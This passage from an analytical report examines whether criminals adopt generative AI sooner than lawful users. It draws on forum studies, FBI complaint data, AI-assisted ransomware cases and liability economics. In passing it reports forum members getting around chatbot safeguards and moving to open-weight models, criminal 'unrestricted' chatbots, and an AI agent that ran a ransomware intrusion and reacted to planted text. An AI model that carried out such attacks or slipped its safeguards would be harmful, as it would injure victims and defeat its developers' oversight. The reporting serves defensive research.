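Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12% of those reported and less than 2% of the full list of possible flaws. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 202 fixes about five months into Project Glasswing. The number of fixes may have tripled between then and November, if the two counts are comparable, but the list of possible flaws grew by roughly 12,000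 in the same period.

The main shortage is of people to confirm each flaw, report it, and design and release a repair. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If a hospital then takes another 471 days to install the patch, an AI that wrote it instantly would shorten the total wait by only about 3%.

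Companies that repair their own code do not have to wait for an overworked volunteer to read their reports, and they have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cloudflare, a large internet services company, found 2,000 bugs in its systems and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'.

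Not everyone trusts these figures, most of which come from the company that sells the models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and disputed the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic says it does so because publishing a flaw before users have installed a fix would help attackers. It now publishes details once a disclosure period ends, but most of its findings are still secret.

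Greater reliability is useful to attackers too. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes a system that reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and produced 948 working exploits, programs that could each use a flaw to give someone with limited access to a computer full control of it. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. OpenAI ran the system itself, so this was a demonstration and not a crime, but a criminal with a similar system could tolerate far less failure than the spammers and scammers who depend on rare successes.

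Attacks outside the laboratory appear to be speeding up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people both discover and exploit flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that in November Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. Attackers with such a tool can wait for a developer to release a patch and then attack organisations that are slow to install it, without having to find a new flaw themselves. The more patches developers release, the more openings these attackers have against a hospital that needs over a year to install each one.

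## Have criminals adopted generative AI sooner than lawful users?

Fraudsters, spammers and blackmailers can use generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code) for much simpler work than finding and exploiting software flaws, and many of them lose almost nothing when it fails. If tolerance for failure gives criminals a head start, large numbers of them should have started using generative AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the technology was still too unreliable for many lawful businesses. If they started at about the same time as everyone else, or waited until the models worked well, tolerance for failure has mattered less than the break-even calculation suggests.

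A direct test would compare, year by year, the share of criminals who use AI with the share of lawful firms that do. Criminals don't answer surveys, so researchers rely on what criminals write to one another, what victims report to the police, and what AI companies notice on their own systems.

### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues found no earlier study of whole criminal communities. They searched their archive of underground forums for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning", and kept every thread with a match. After discarding threads that began before November 2022, they had 97,895, the latest from 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search words also included "model" and "prompt".

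Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads. The team drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from threads that software had grouped by topic. To find the remaining 2,603, it had an open-weight OpenAI model search the whole collection for discussions of AI-assisted hacking and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it). One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

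About a fifth of the threads the model picked were irrelevant, and it put almost all the others in the wrong category. Its selection alone would also have been misleading, because it consisted mostly of long conversations about coding. The random samples contained many everyday uses of AI that the model had not been asked to find, and these were far more common. The model flagged only 2.7% of the 97,895 threads as discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking.

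Sellers of criminal chatbots moved early. In early 2023, a forum member advertised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal, and others soon offered products such as WormGPT. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that Lin and colleagues carried out that year, which traced 212 such services to only eight underlying systems. Lin and colleagues got the services to write malicious code and phishing emails, so the sellers' claims were at least partly true.

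But few buyers seem to have benefited much from these bots. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats that covered forbidden subjects in general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone using such a bot successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool. In 2024 people who said they had developed one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a widely known trick. Interest had been falling since the start of that year.

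This fits poorly with the prediction. A criminal with a very low break-even success rate should be willing to use a cheap chatbot that often fails, and these bots were on sale within months of ChatGPT's release.

### Why novices gained so little

Mainstream chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. One forum member spent an hour trying ten email-sorting scripts from the internet without success, then ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the success stories involved similarly ordinary programming, often for a lawful job or a hobby. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. When one member posted a method for disguising malware with a DeepSeek model, another replied that criminals who worked this way would make a security analyst's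 job easy.

Experienced members told beginners that somebody who doesn't understand code cannot tell which part of an AI-written program has broken, or describe the fault well enough for the AI to repair it. Checking an attempt (v in the earlier formula for repeated attempts) is hard for a beginner, so being able to make each attempt easily does not help much. Another member would not trust an AI with a large program, because a few wrong characters would break it, whereas a chatbot's conversation didn't have to be exactly right.

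Hughes and colleagues find a further reason in how cybercrime is organised. Since the 2000s it has split into specialised trades. One group breaks into computers, another rents out networks of hijacked machines, and customers buy the finished service instead of learning the skills. Scripts, website templates and fraud guides circulate on the forums, and sellers often give them away once they become less effective, so a beginner can copy one without AI. The difficult parts are administration, finding customers, avoiding detection and turning the proceeds into usable money, so faster coding removes only a small obstacle.

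If a free script already does the job, the gain from switching to AI (V in the break-even formula) is close to zero, so switching is not worthwhile even for someone who loses nothing when an attempt fails.

Criminals are also badly placed to experiment. They have no investors, information spreads poorly among people who distrust each other, and competitors may rob them. Hughes and colleagues expect many criminal innovations to fail before they reach any scale. A spammer can therefore tolerate a million ignored emails but not six months of work on a new product that never earns anything. A lawful start-up with investors may tolerate a failed product much better.

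### Where criminals did take it up

Adoption was strongest in schemes that earned very little per attempt and already depended on automation. One example is search-engine fraud, in which people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect money from advertisers. Forum members discussed AI-written articles heavily in the months after ChatGPT's release, then steadily less. Hughes and colleagues think the discussion may have declined because the methods worked, which left people with less reason to ask for advice.

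Others used chatbots to write ebooks to sell, run social media accounts or produce publicity for dubious cryptocurrencies. These schemes often made modest sums, in some cases a few hundred dollars a week, and took more work than their promoters implied. Ebook sellers copied text back and forth, edited it and tried to make it sound human. People who ran bots added automated posts slowly, at irregular intervals, so that platforms would not ban them.

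Text also lost value as AI made it cheap to produce. From 2024 onwards, website owners complained that their income was falling, partly because Google had begun answering searches with AI summaries, so fewer people clicked through to their pages. Many responded by using AI to publish even more. When each page earns less, V falls and the break-even success rate rises, so a scheme that can be profitable despite frequent failure at first may become less tolerant of failure as more people copy it.

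Some romance scammers and people who sell sexual chats under a false identity used AI to hold more conversations at once. Others used it to make a few conversations more convincing, or to get fake accounts through identity checks. One seller described answering messages in a cloned voice and saving deepfake video calls (which show a computer-generated face) for customers who demanded proof. But members also reported that a complicated question could expose a bot, that potential victims had become more suspicious, and that some of them now preferred AI companions to strangers. By late 2025, one member was advising a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

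The clearest early adopters were people who made fake nude images. In the second quarter of 2023, a forum member offered to make them of any woman for $1 each, or $40 for 50. A buyer who received a bad image lost a dollar, and the woman in it bore almost all of the harm. Most lawful companies did not want this business, so they gave the seller little competition. Hughes and colleagues add that a paid service could exist only because most people couldn't easily make such images themselves, and they suggest tracking its price to measure how well safeguards work.

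### How much safeguards slowed them down

Forum members had some early success in bypassing mainstream chatbots' safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that the methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Several moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method keeps working because the developer cannot change the copy. Those models were slower, produced much lower quality output, and needed expensive hardware.

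Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI companies' safeguards were effective at hindering misuse. A determined person could still get around them, but it was harder to sell a criminal service to hundreds of people, because the service had to keep working and a workaround might fail before the first customers had paid.

It is less clear how much of the low adoption this explains. A criminal who wants help with an ordinary program has no safeguard to overcome, because the request looks innocent. The lack of interest in AI-written malware could come from refusals, the supply of free scripts, or the models' poor performance at the time, and the forum data cannot separate these causes.

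Better models did change behaviour. Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. They found that criminals began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, about when lawful industry did. The criminals used it mainly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that it produced nothing useful. Many people announced a finished project and then admitted that they couldn't make money from it. Others pretended to resell Claude subscriptions and cheated the buyers.

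Criminals and software companies seem to have waited for roughly the same improvement in AI before coding with it. If criminals had needed much less reliability, they should have started well before the companies did. Criminals also need their programs for managing customers or bots to run.

### The stages of a fraud

Studies of hacking forums may understate the use of AI in fraud, where text, voices and faces matter more than code. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the anonymous network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of a fraud. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

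| Stage of the fraud | What its communities discuss | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund tricks | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks and their checks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
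| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up in only 0.30% of posts and comments, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. The rate rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but nobody in the execution community mentioned AI until May 2024, and nobody in the laundering community did until February 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that criminals have adopted AI quickly where they share knowledge but hardly at all where they carry out the fraud.

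The execution and laundering communities are tiny, so they would have few mentions of AI even if their members were as interested in it as everyone else. But they had only eight mentions between them, far fewer than the about 30 they would have had at the technique communities' rate. Forgers have an obvious use for image generators in making fake identity documents. They mentioned AI slightly more often than people discussing fraud methods did, although Sundriyal and colleagues group forgers with the later stages that AI has barely touched.

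In the two remaining communities, posts about attacking banks drew few replies, but the posters may have continued in private, so their silence is harder to interpret than the launderers'. The launderers talked more than anyone else in the sample, with nearly six comments per post, yet almost none of the talk was about AI. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that launderers discuss their plans so carefully because a mistake can freeze an account, lose the money or leave a trail. If so, the theory of failure costs would predict their lack of interest in AI, though they may simply have found no use for it.

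Mentions of AI are a poor measure of its use. They include complaints about ChatGPT but miss members who use it for every message to a victim without posting about it. The subject can also become ordinary. In the hacking community, posts about AI got no more replies than other posts, whereas in the stolen-card communities they got a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether people working in the later stages have little use for AI, have yet to adopt it, or prefer not to discuss it in a semi-public forum.

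### What victims report

AI looks like a much bigger problem in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. The centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, or 2.2% of all complaints. Reported losses in these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in AI-related complaints |
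| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | 4.7% | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 |

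Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Scammers befriend people online, persuade them to put money into a fake trading platform, and show them invented profits. The FBI says AI helps them generate thousands of different conversations, as well as videos of celebrities recommending the investment. The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $145,000, so even a very unreliable system can be profitable.

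Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until somebody pays, hardly appears in the AI figures. Victims see a scammer's messages and videos but seldom the code that attacked them, so they could easily miss AI's part in the attack. The bureau also warns that its figures for ransomware losses are artificially low, because many organisations report no amount and the totals leave out lost business.

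The label "AI related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would include a victim of a fake "AI trading robot" that used no AI, and someone who merely suspected that a voice on the phone was artificial. It would miss anyone who was deceived by AI without realising it. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of over $8 billion as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most scammers were not using AI.

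The figures are of little use for dating criminals' adoption of AI, because the bureau did not record AI separately in 2023 or 2024. Total losses are at best a rough guide. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and then took another three years to double. Losses have kept growing during the AI boom, but more slowly in percentage terms than before it. Changes in cryptocurrency prices and in people's willingness to report fraud could hide an effect of AI in either direction.

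Many of the gangs behind the biggest frauds already had plenty of workers. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. A gang that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by replacing them with a chatbot, although AI could still help the workers write in a language they don't know.

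### What AI companies see

Companies that run AI models can observe some criminal use directly. In November 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time. They were also deploying malware that used AI while it ran to change its behaviour during an attack. In February 2026 Google reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster.

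By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found its first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Several prominent criminal groups planned to use this one in a mass attack. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check in a widely used administration tool. Google told the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

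The code was recognizably AI-written because it was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the AI had invented. The false score did the criminals no harm because the exploit did not depend on it, whereas a hospital's security team might use the same score to decide what to repair first. The case illustrates a difference in tolerance for failure, but it came years after ChatGPT's release and after Google's Big Sleep had begun finding flaws for defenders.

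Other attackers tried to make AI's results more reliable before using them, which suggests that errors caused them problems. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Some groups practised with AI agents on deliberately vulnerable systems. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that used Gemini to operate a victim's phone, contained instructions meant to stop the model from making things up.

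Google also found that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and solving problems with their work. Propagandists from several countries used AI to write, translate and create images, but Google saw no breakthrough in their campaigns' capabilities. Criminals and spies put much of their ingenuity into getting access, using automated systems that opened accounts, used up the free trials and switched to new accounts.

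Google's assessments became more serious during the autumn. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its latest update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, referring to attacks in which AI agents carry out a series of steps themselves.

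### Why the accounts differ

The disagreement is partly about who was sampled. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anybody can join, so their sample leaves out spies, invitation-only groups and most large criminal organisations. The groups with the zero-day exploit had a strong reason to keep quiet, because the flaw would have been fixed if they had published it. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and the dating-app studio with its millions of messages came to light because Anthropic could see how the operators used Claude, and neither would necessarily have left a trace on a forum.

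Hughes and colleagues argue that a widespread change should have become visible on the forums, because when criminals find a method that works, others usually turn it into a product or a guide and sell it there. They found no market in AI services for running hijacked networks, laundering money or spreading malware. This is good evidence against a general transformation up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about tools that criminals can buy directly from lawful companies. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, which left little for a criminal seller to offer.

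AI companies see their own customers and whatever their investigators find elsewhere, and they publish the cases they consider interesting. Readers don't know how many criminals tried AI and gave up, so they cannot work out how common success is. A growing list of cases could come from more crime or from better detection. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major threat. Sellers on criminal forums exaggerate too, and people making good money may prefer not to advertise their method.

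Most forum discussion of deepfakes in business fraud was about news reports. Yet the FBI's figures include 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, with losses averaging about $224,000. A few professional groups could cause losses on that scale without the wider underground learning how.

The Dread collection ends in January 2026 and Hughes and colleagues' in July, while Google's most alarming report appeared in November. Models are improving so fast that low adoption in the summer is compatible with a sharp increase by the end of the year, though that would still be late for a group expected to adopt the technology before lawful users.

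### Which crimes fit the prediction

Fake nude images best fit the claim that criminals adopted generative AI sooner than lawful users. Sellers offered them within months of ChatGPT's release, customers could accept poor results, and careful companies stayed out of the market. Operators of spam websites and social media bots also adopted AI early and made money despite frequent failures, but it is hard to say they were sooner, because ordinary people and businesses were trying the same chatbots at the same time. Some of the forum schemes, such as selling AI-written ebooks, can be legal.

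Romance and investment scammers can tolerate many failures because each attempt costs little and a rare success brings in a lot of money. The forum evidence shows that romance scammers were using AI by 2025, often with a person still supervising, and the FBI's figures suggest that investment fraudsters use it too. Neither source establishes that they started before lawful sales and customer-service departments did.

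The prediction is less accurate for crimes that depend on working software. Criminals began coding with AI at about the same time as lawful programmers, and those who could already code gained the most. There is little evidence of early use in ransomware, and the first known criminal zero-day exploit made with AI appeared after models had become good at finding software flaws. Money launderers, who can lose the money they handle through a single mistake, have shown almost no interest in AI.

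Tolerance for failure has thus predicted which crimes attract AI better than it has predicted when criminals adopt it. If a free script or forced labor already works, being able to survive AI's failures is not enough reason for criminals to switch.

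## When does failure cost criminals something?

The break-even calculation combines everything an operator loses by failing into a single number, L. Real criminals face several kinds of loss, and the mix depends on the crime.

### What there is to lose

Arrest is the most serious loss, although few failures lead to it. The risk can depend more on who the victim is than on whether the attack works. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate, a partner who carries out attacks with the gang's software, targeted a children's hospital. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) notes that the Russian-linked gangs Qilin and Cl0p consistently avoid victims at home, which presumably gives local police less reason to pursue them. An AI agent that chose the wrong victim could therefore endanger a gang even if the attack worked.

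Criminals lose accounts and servers more often, but this usually does them less harm. A fraudster can replace a banned account quickly. A police raid on a gang's servers does more damage because it can also reveal the gang's secrets, as happened to the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024.

Exploits lose their value as people learn about them. One of the Golden Gate Institute's panelists described criminals rushing to use each cheap new exploit against every vulnerable organisation they could find, and running out of victims within a couple of weeks. These criminals lose more by waiting than they do from a failed attack. A criminal with a secret zero-day exploit has reason to be more careful, because one detected attempt may lead the software's maker to fix the flaw for everyone.

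Failure can hurt criminals who rely on their reputation to make victims, partners or customers believe a promise. It can also hurt those trying something new, who have no investors and must use their own savings. Hughes and colleagues add that police pressure and competition from lawful technology companies often reduce the number of skilled people available to criminals.

Criminals who run bulk fraud lose little when a scam message fails. The message reveals no valuable exploit and breaks no promise to a customer, and the police are unlikely to investigate it. The main risk is that someone reports it and a platform or email provider blocks the rest of the campaign.

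### Ransomware that cannot restore the files

Ransomware has to lock the victim's files and later restore them, and the gang may not discover that the restoration fails until somebody has paid.

Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* describes such a failure in Sicarii, a ransomware service that began recruiting affiliates in December 2025. Researchers at the security company Halcyon found that the program discards the key needed to restore the files, so neither the victim nor the gang can recover them. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser therefore advised victims not to pay.

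VECT, another service that appeared that month, has a similar fault. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found that the ransomware permanently destroys parts of every file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most databases, backups and ordinary office documents. Smaller files can be restored, and VECT's ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as a sample. A victim could run that test successfully and then pay for larger files that nobody can repair. Every version Check Point Research had examined by April 2026 had the fault.

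*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a third case, in which an AI agent broke into a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, found that the agent's code displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, and concluded that paying the ransom could not bring the records back. However, the agent read the output of its other commands, so its operator may still have the key in a log.

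The payment might not have reached the operator either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in programming documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, so Clark could not rule out that the operator had supplied it.

### Did AI cause the faults?

The evidence that AI contributed to Sicarii's key-handling error is weak. Halcyon had only "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, and said this could have contributed to the error. Check Point Research, which had studied Sicarii earlier, called the ransomware functional and did not report the fault. A Sicarii operator told Check Point's researchers that AI had helped build the gang's website, but that is not evidence that AI wrote the malware. The operator also seemed inexperienced, asking openly for ransomware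 in public chat groups, and a beginner could have mishandled a key without AI.

For VECT, the clue that AI may have been involved is that its Linux-based versions refuse to run in certain former Soviet countries, including Ukraine. Most gangs stopped exempting Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. Check Point Research suggests that either an AI model trained on older material wrote the code or the developers reused an old program. Even if AI did write the list of exempt countries, a person may have written the faulty encryption.

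Human developers made such mistakes before AI could write their code. IBM's *From thanos to prometheus* describes ransomware with encryption so flawed that the company's researchers could restore the files without a key. A gang that makes this kind of error loses its ransom as soon as victims learn they can recover their files for free, whereas a gang that has destroyed the files can still collect money until victims learn that the files are gone.

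The evidence is much stronger for the attack Clark describes. The agent issued more than 600 pieces of code, full of comments explaining its choices, and responded to text planted on a machine it had entered. After one failed login, it worked out the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. But Clark could not see the operator's instructions, so it is unclear whether the model or the operator decided how to handle the key.

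The fault may not have lasted long. Less than three weeks after the first report, Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) reported that the same attacker was using new ransomware aimed at AI models. According to The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE ransomware targets AI* (2026), that program stores its key in encrypted form, which should allow the operator to recover the key. An attacker who can correct a mistake this quickly may lose little more than one ransom.

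### Do victims stop paying?

By some measures, victims have become less willing to pay. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) reports that 19% of the extortion victims Coveware handled between April and June paid, the lowest share on record. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis showing that the share who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the latest decline partly to victims' growing awareness that payment may not get them what they want.

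But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%. Part of the difference may be that many gangs now only steal data and threaten to publish it. A victim can test a decryption key immediately but cannot check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything.

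Victims have good reason to doubt that criminals will delete stolen data. Police who raided LockBit found data that the gang had told paying victims it would delete. The gang had lost nothing by breaking its promises while this stayed secret. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole data from the software company Klue and said it was taking steps to delete it, reportedly after receiving a ransom. Another group then produced samples of the data and demanded money.

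None of these figures shows how many victims refused to pay because of broken decryption. Better backups also give victims less reason to pay. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and benefits if companies think paying is pointless. Fewer victims now pay, but Chainalysis found that total ransomware revenue hardly changed in 2025, while the median payment rose 368%, to nearly $60,000.

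VECT may have made money despite its fault. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* reports the gang's claim that it attacked 154 organisations and received "tens of successful payments" within two months. The claim is hard to believe because gangs usually publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, and Check Point Research found only two names on VECT's website in April.

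A gang that cannot restore files also harms its competitors, because victims who have heard about VECT may refuse to pay any gang without a good record. Negotiators can check whether an established gang's decryptors have worked in the past. A newcomer has little reputation to lose, and other gangs bear part of the damage from its failures. People working alone or in small groups accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter, up from 13% in the first.

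### Selling to other criminals

Sellers of criminal services need repeat customers. According to Hughes and colleagues, this trade grew partly out of customer support, because early hacking tools were so hard to use that buyers needed help setting them up. If a customer pays $100 a month and would have stayed for a year, a tool that breaks after the first payment costs the seller $1,100 in future income, while a swindler who always planned to disappear after that payment loses nothing.

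When ransomware fails, the customer may lose more than the seller. An affiliate of VECT has to break into a company, risk arrest and negotiate a ransom before discovering that the software has destroyed the files. The software's advertised choice between fast and thorough encryption also does nothing. Dissatisfied affiliates can move to another gang, but they first have to notice the problem, and Check Point Research found the file destruction by reverse-engineering the software.

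To build trust, most ransomware gangs choose affiliates by reputation or charge them a fee. VECT instead gave access to every registered member of a large criminal forum. This quickly brought in potential partners, including people without the experience to judge the product.

Criminals can also fake a reputation for a time. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes an apparently AI-assisted group that listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. Much of the data it published came from older leaks, so potential partners who judged the group only by its number of listed victims would have overestimated its success.

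### Spies who can afford to be caught

A state intelligence service caught inside a foreign ministry can lose years of access, along with any other operation that used the same methods. A Golden Gate Institute panelist described a "glass house" effect, in which governments hold back because their own systems are vulnerable to retaliation.

Yet some spies tolerate a lot of failure. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues studied a campaign against the Indian government and its embassies that they link, with medium confidence, to a Pakistani group. The attackers used AI to produce a new variant of malware every day, much of it poor. One program meant to steal passwords had a placeholder instead of the address of the attackers' server, so it could not send them anything. The researchers consider the evidence of AI use conclusive because they found traces of AI coding tools in the project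 files and emojis in the programs.

The group protected itself by infecting most victims with several programs and keeping older, human-checked tools as a backup. Suppose it installs three programs and defenders have a 50% chance of finding each. If the discoveries are independent, defenders find all three only 12.5% of the time. But if finding one prompts a search that uncovers the rest, the group loses all three 87.5% of the time. Extra malware is therefore most useful against victims who remove what they find without looking further.

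The attackers also had much less to lose from their mistakes than an intelligence service with a zero-day exploit or an informant to protect. They apparently got in through malicious emails, and their faulty programs were easy to replace.

### What AI makes cheaper to replace

Failure may soon no longer set criminals back. This is most plausible when all they lose is a program, scam message or false biography, because AI can write another in minutes.

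| Crime | What AI makes cheaper to replace | What a failure can still cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk fraud | Messages, websites and false identities | The rest of the campaign, if a platform or bank blocks it |
| Ransomware | Code, ransom notes and the gang's website | Access to the victim, and victims' belief that paying works |
| Sale of criminal services | New versions and advertisements | Customers and a good record |
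| State espionage | Disposable malware | Hidden access, sources and freedom from retaliation |

Cheaper replacements lower the break-even success rate more when replacement makes up most of the cost of a failure. The figures here are again invented. The earlier scammer loses a $5 account with each failure, so a 90% cut in the price of a new account lowers the break-even rate from 1% to about 0.1%. A ransomware gang gains $150,000 from a success, and a failure costs it $2,000 in replacement tools and $20,000 in lost partners, lost access and the risk of arrest. The same 90% cut in the price of tools lowers the gang's break-even rate only from about 13% to 12%.

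An attack on British schools in September 2026 illustrates how AI can help criminals recover quickly from some failures. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu suggests that a person chose the main steps while a language model dealt with commands that failed. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the failed attempt, however much of the command had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. The attacker still risked detection by linking the schools' separate networks, since Baciu notes that such links are rare enough for defenders to set an alert for them.

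Exploits are harder to classify. Losing one matters less if AI can find another flaw for a few thousand dollars. But if a ministry has discovered that somebody was spying on it, its staff may be watching more closely when the spies return with a new exploit.

AI could also bring in attackers who have little to lose. Clark argues that running ransomware now requires only the money to run an agent, and that stolen access to AI models can cut that cost almost to zero. The Golden Gate Institute argues similarly that many small countries cannot match today's criminal gangs, and that if AI gave them the ability, some might worry less about retaliation than larger powers do. Attackers' average tolerance for failure could then rise even if established gangs and spy agencies stayed just as cautious.

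### Attackers who want damage or attention

A broken decryption program doesn't matter to an attacker who never intended to restore the files. If VECT got into a company's computers and ruined its databases, an extortionist would be unable to provide the recovery the victim was supposed to pay for, but a saboteur would have succeeded. The program's success rate therefore depends on what its user is trying to do.

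It is often hard to tell which kind of attacker is involved. Sicarii demands money, but it also tries to wipe disks and stop computers from restarting, and it uses extremist Israeli symbols. Check Point Research suspects that this identity is an act, possibly meant to shift blame to someone else. FunkSec mixed crime with political hacking, and Coveware by Veeam warns that lone attackers may want status or political attention as well as money. A failed attack may still bring them that status or attention if it makes the news.

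Failure can still hurt these attackers. Malware destroys nothing if defenders remove it before it runs, and a saboteur who loses a zero-day exploit has to find another way in, as an extortionist would. A government also risks retaliation, which could be much worse if its program spreads beyond the target.

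## Why does failure cost careful developers more than reckless ones?

A lawful developer has a registered address, a bank account and named directors, so the people it harms can find it and sue. It therefore has more to lose than most criminals who use its models. Yet lawful developers differ widely in the risks they accept, even under the same laws.

### What a company can lose

Lawsuits can cost a company money and force it to change its products. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice. Executives may be at risk too. Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with the company, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against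 OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

Regulators can fine a company or take away a permit it needs to operate. Customers, investors and staff can leave. OpenAI lost experienced researchers to a new competitor when a group of employees who disagreed with the company's direction, including on safety, left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

These threats are much weaker against a company with no customers, no reputation and little money.

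### A company can lose only what it has

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident, h the harm it would do and w the company's assets. If the company has to pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was, it keeps its average costs lowest by choosing x to minimise

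x + p(x)·min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A company that can pay for all the harm takes all of it into account. A poorer one ignores everything above w. Shavell proved that a company with very low assets takes no care at all, and that above some level of assets, care increases with wealth.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a $200,000 precaution cuts its chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves a company that can pay the full damages $1 million on average, so it is worth buying. A company with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $10,000 on average and the company won't buy it.

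Now suppose that the company can keep halving the chance of an accident for another $200,000 each time.

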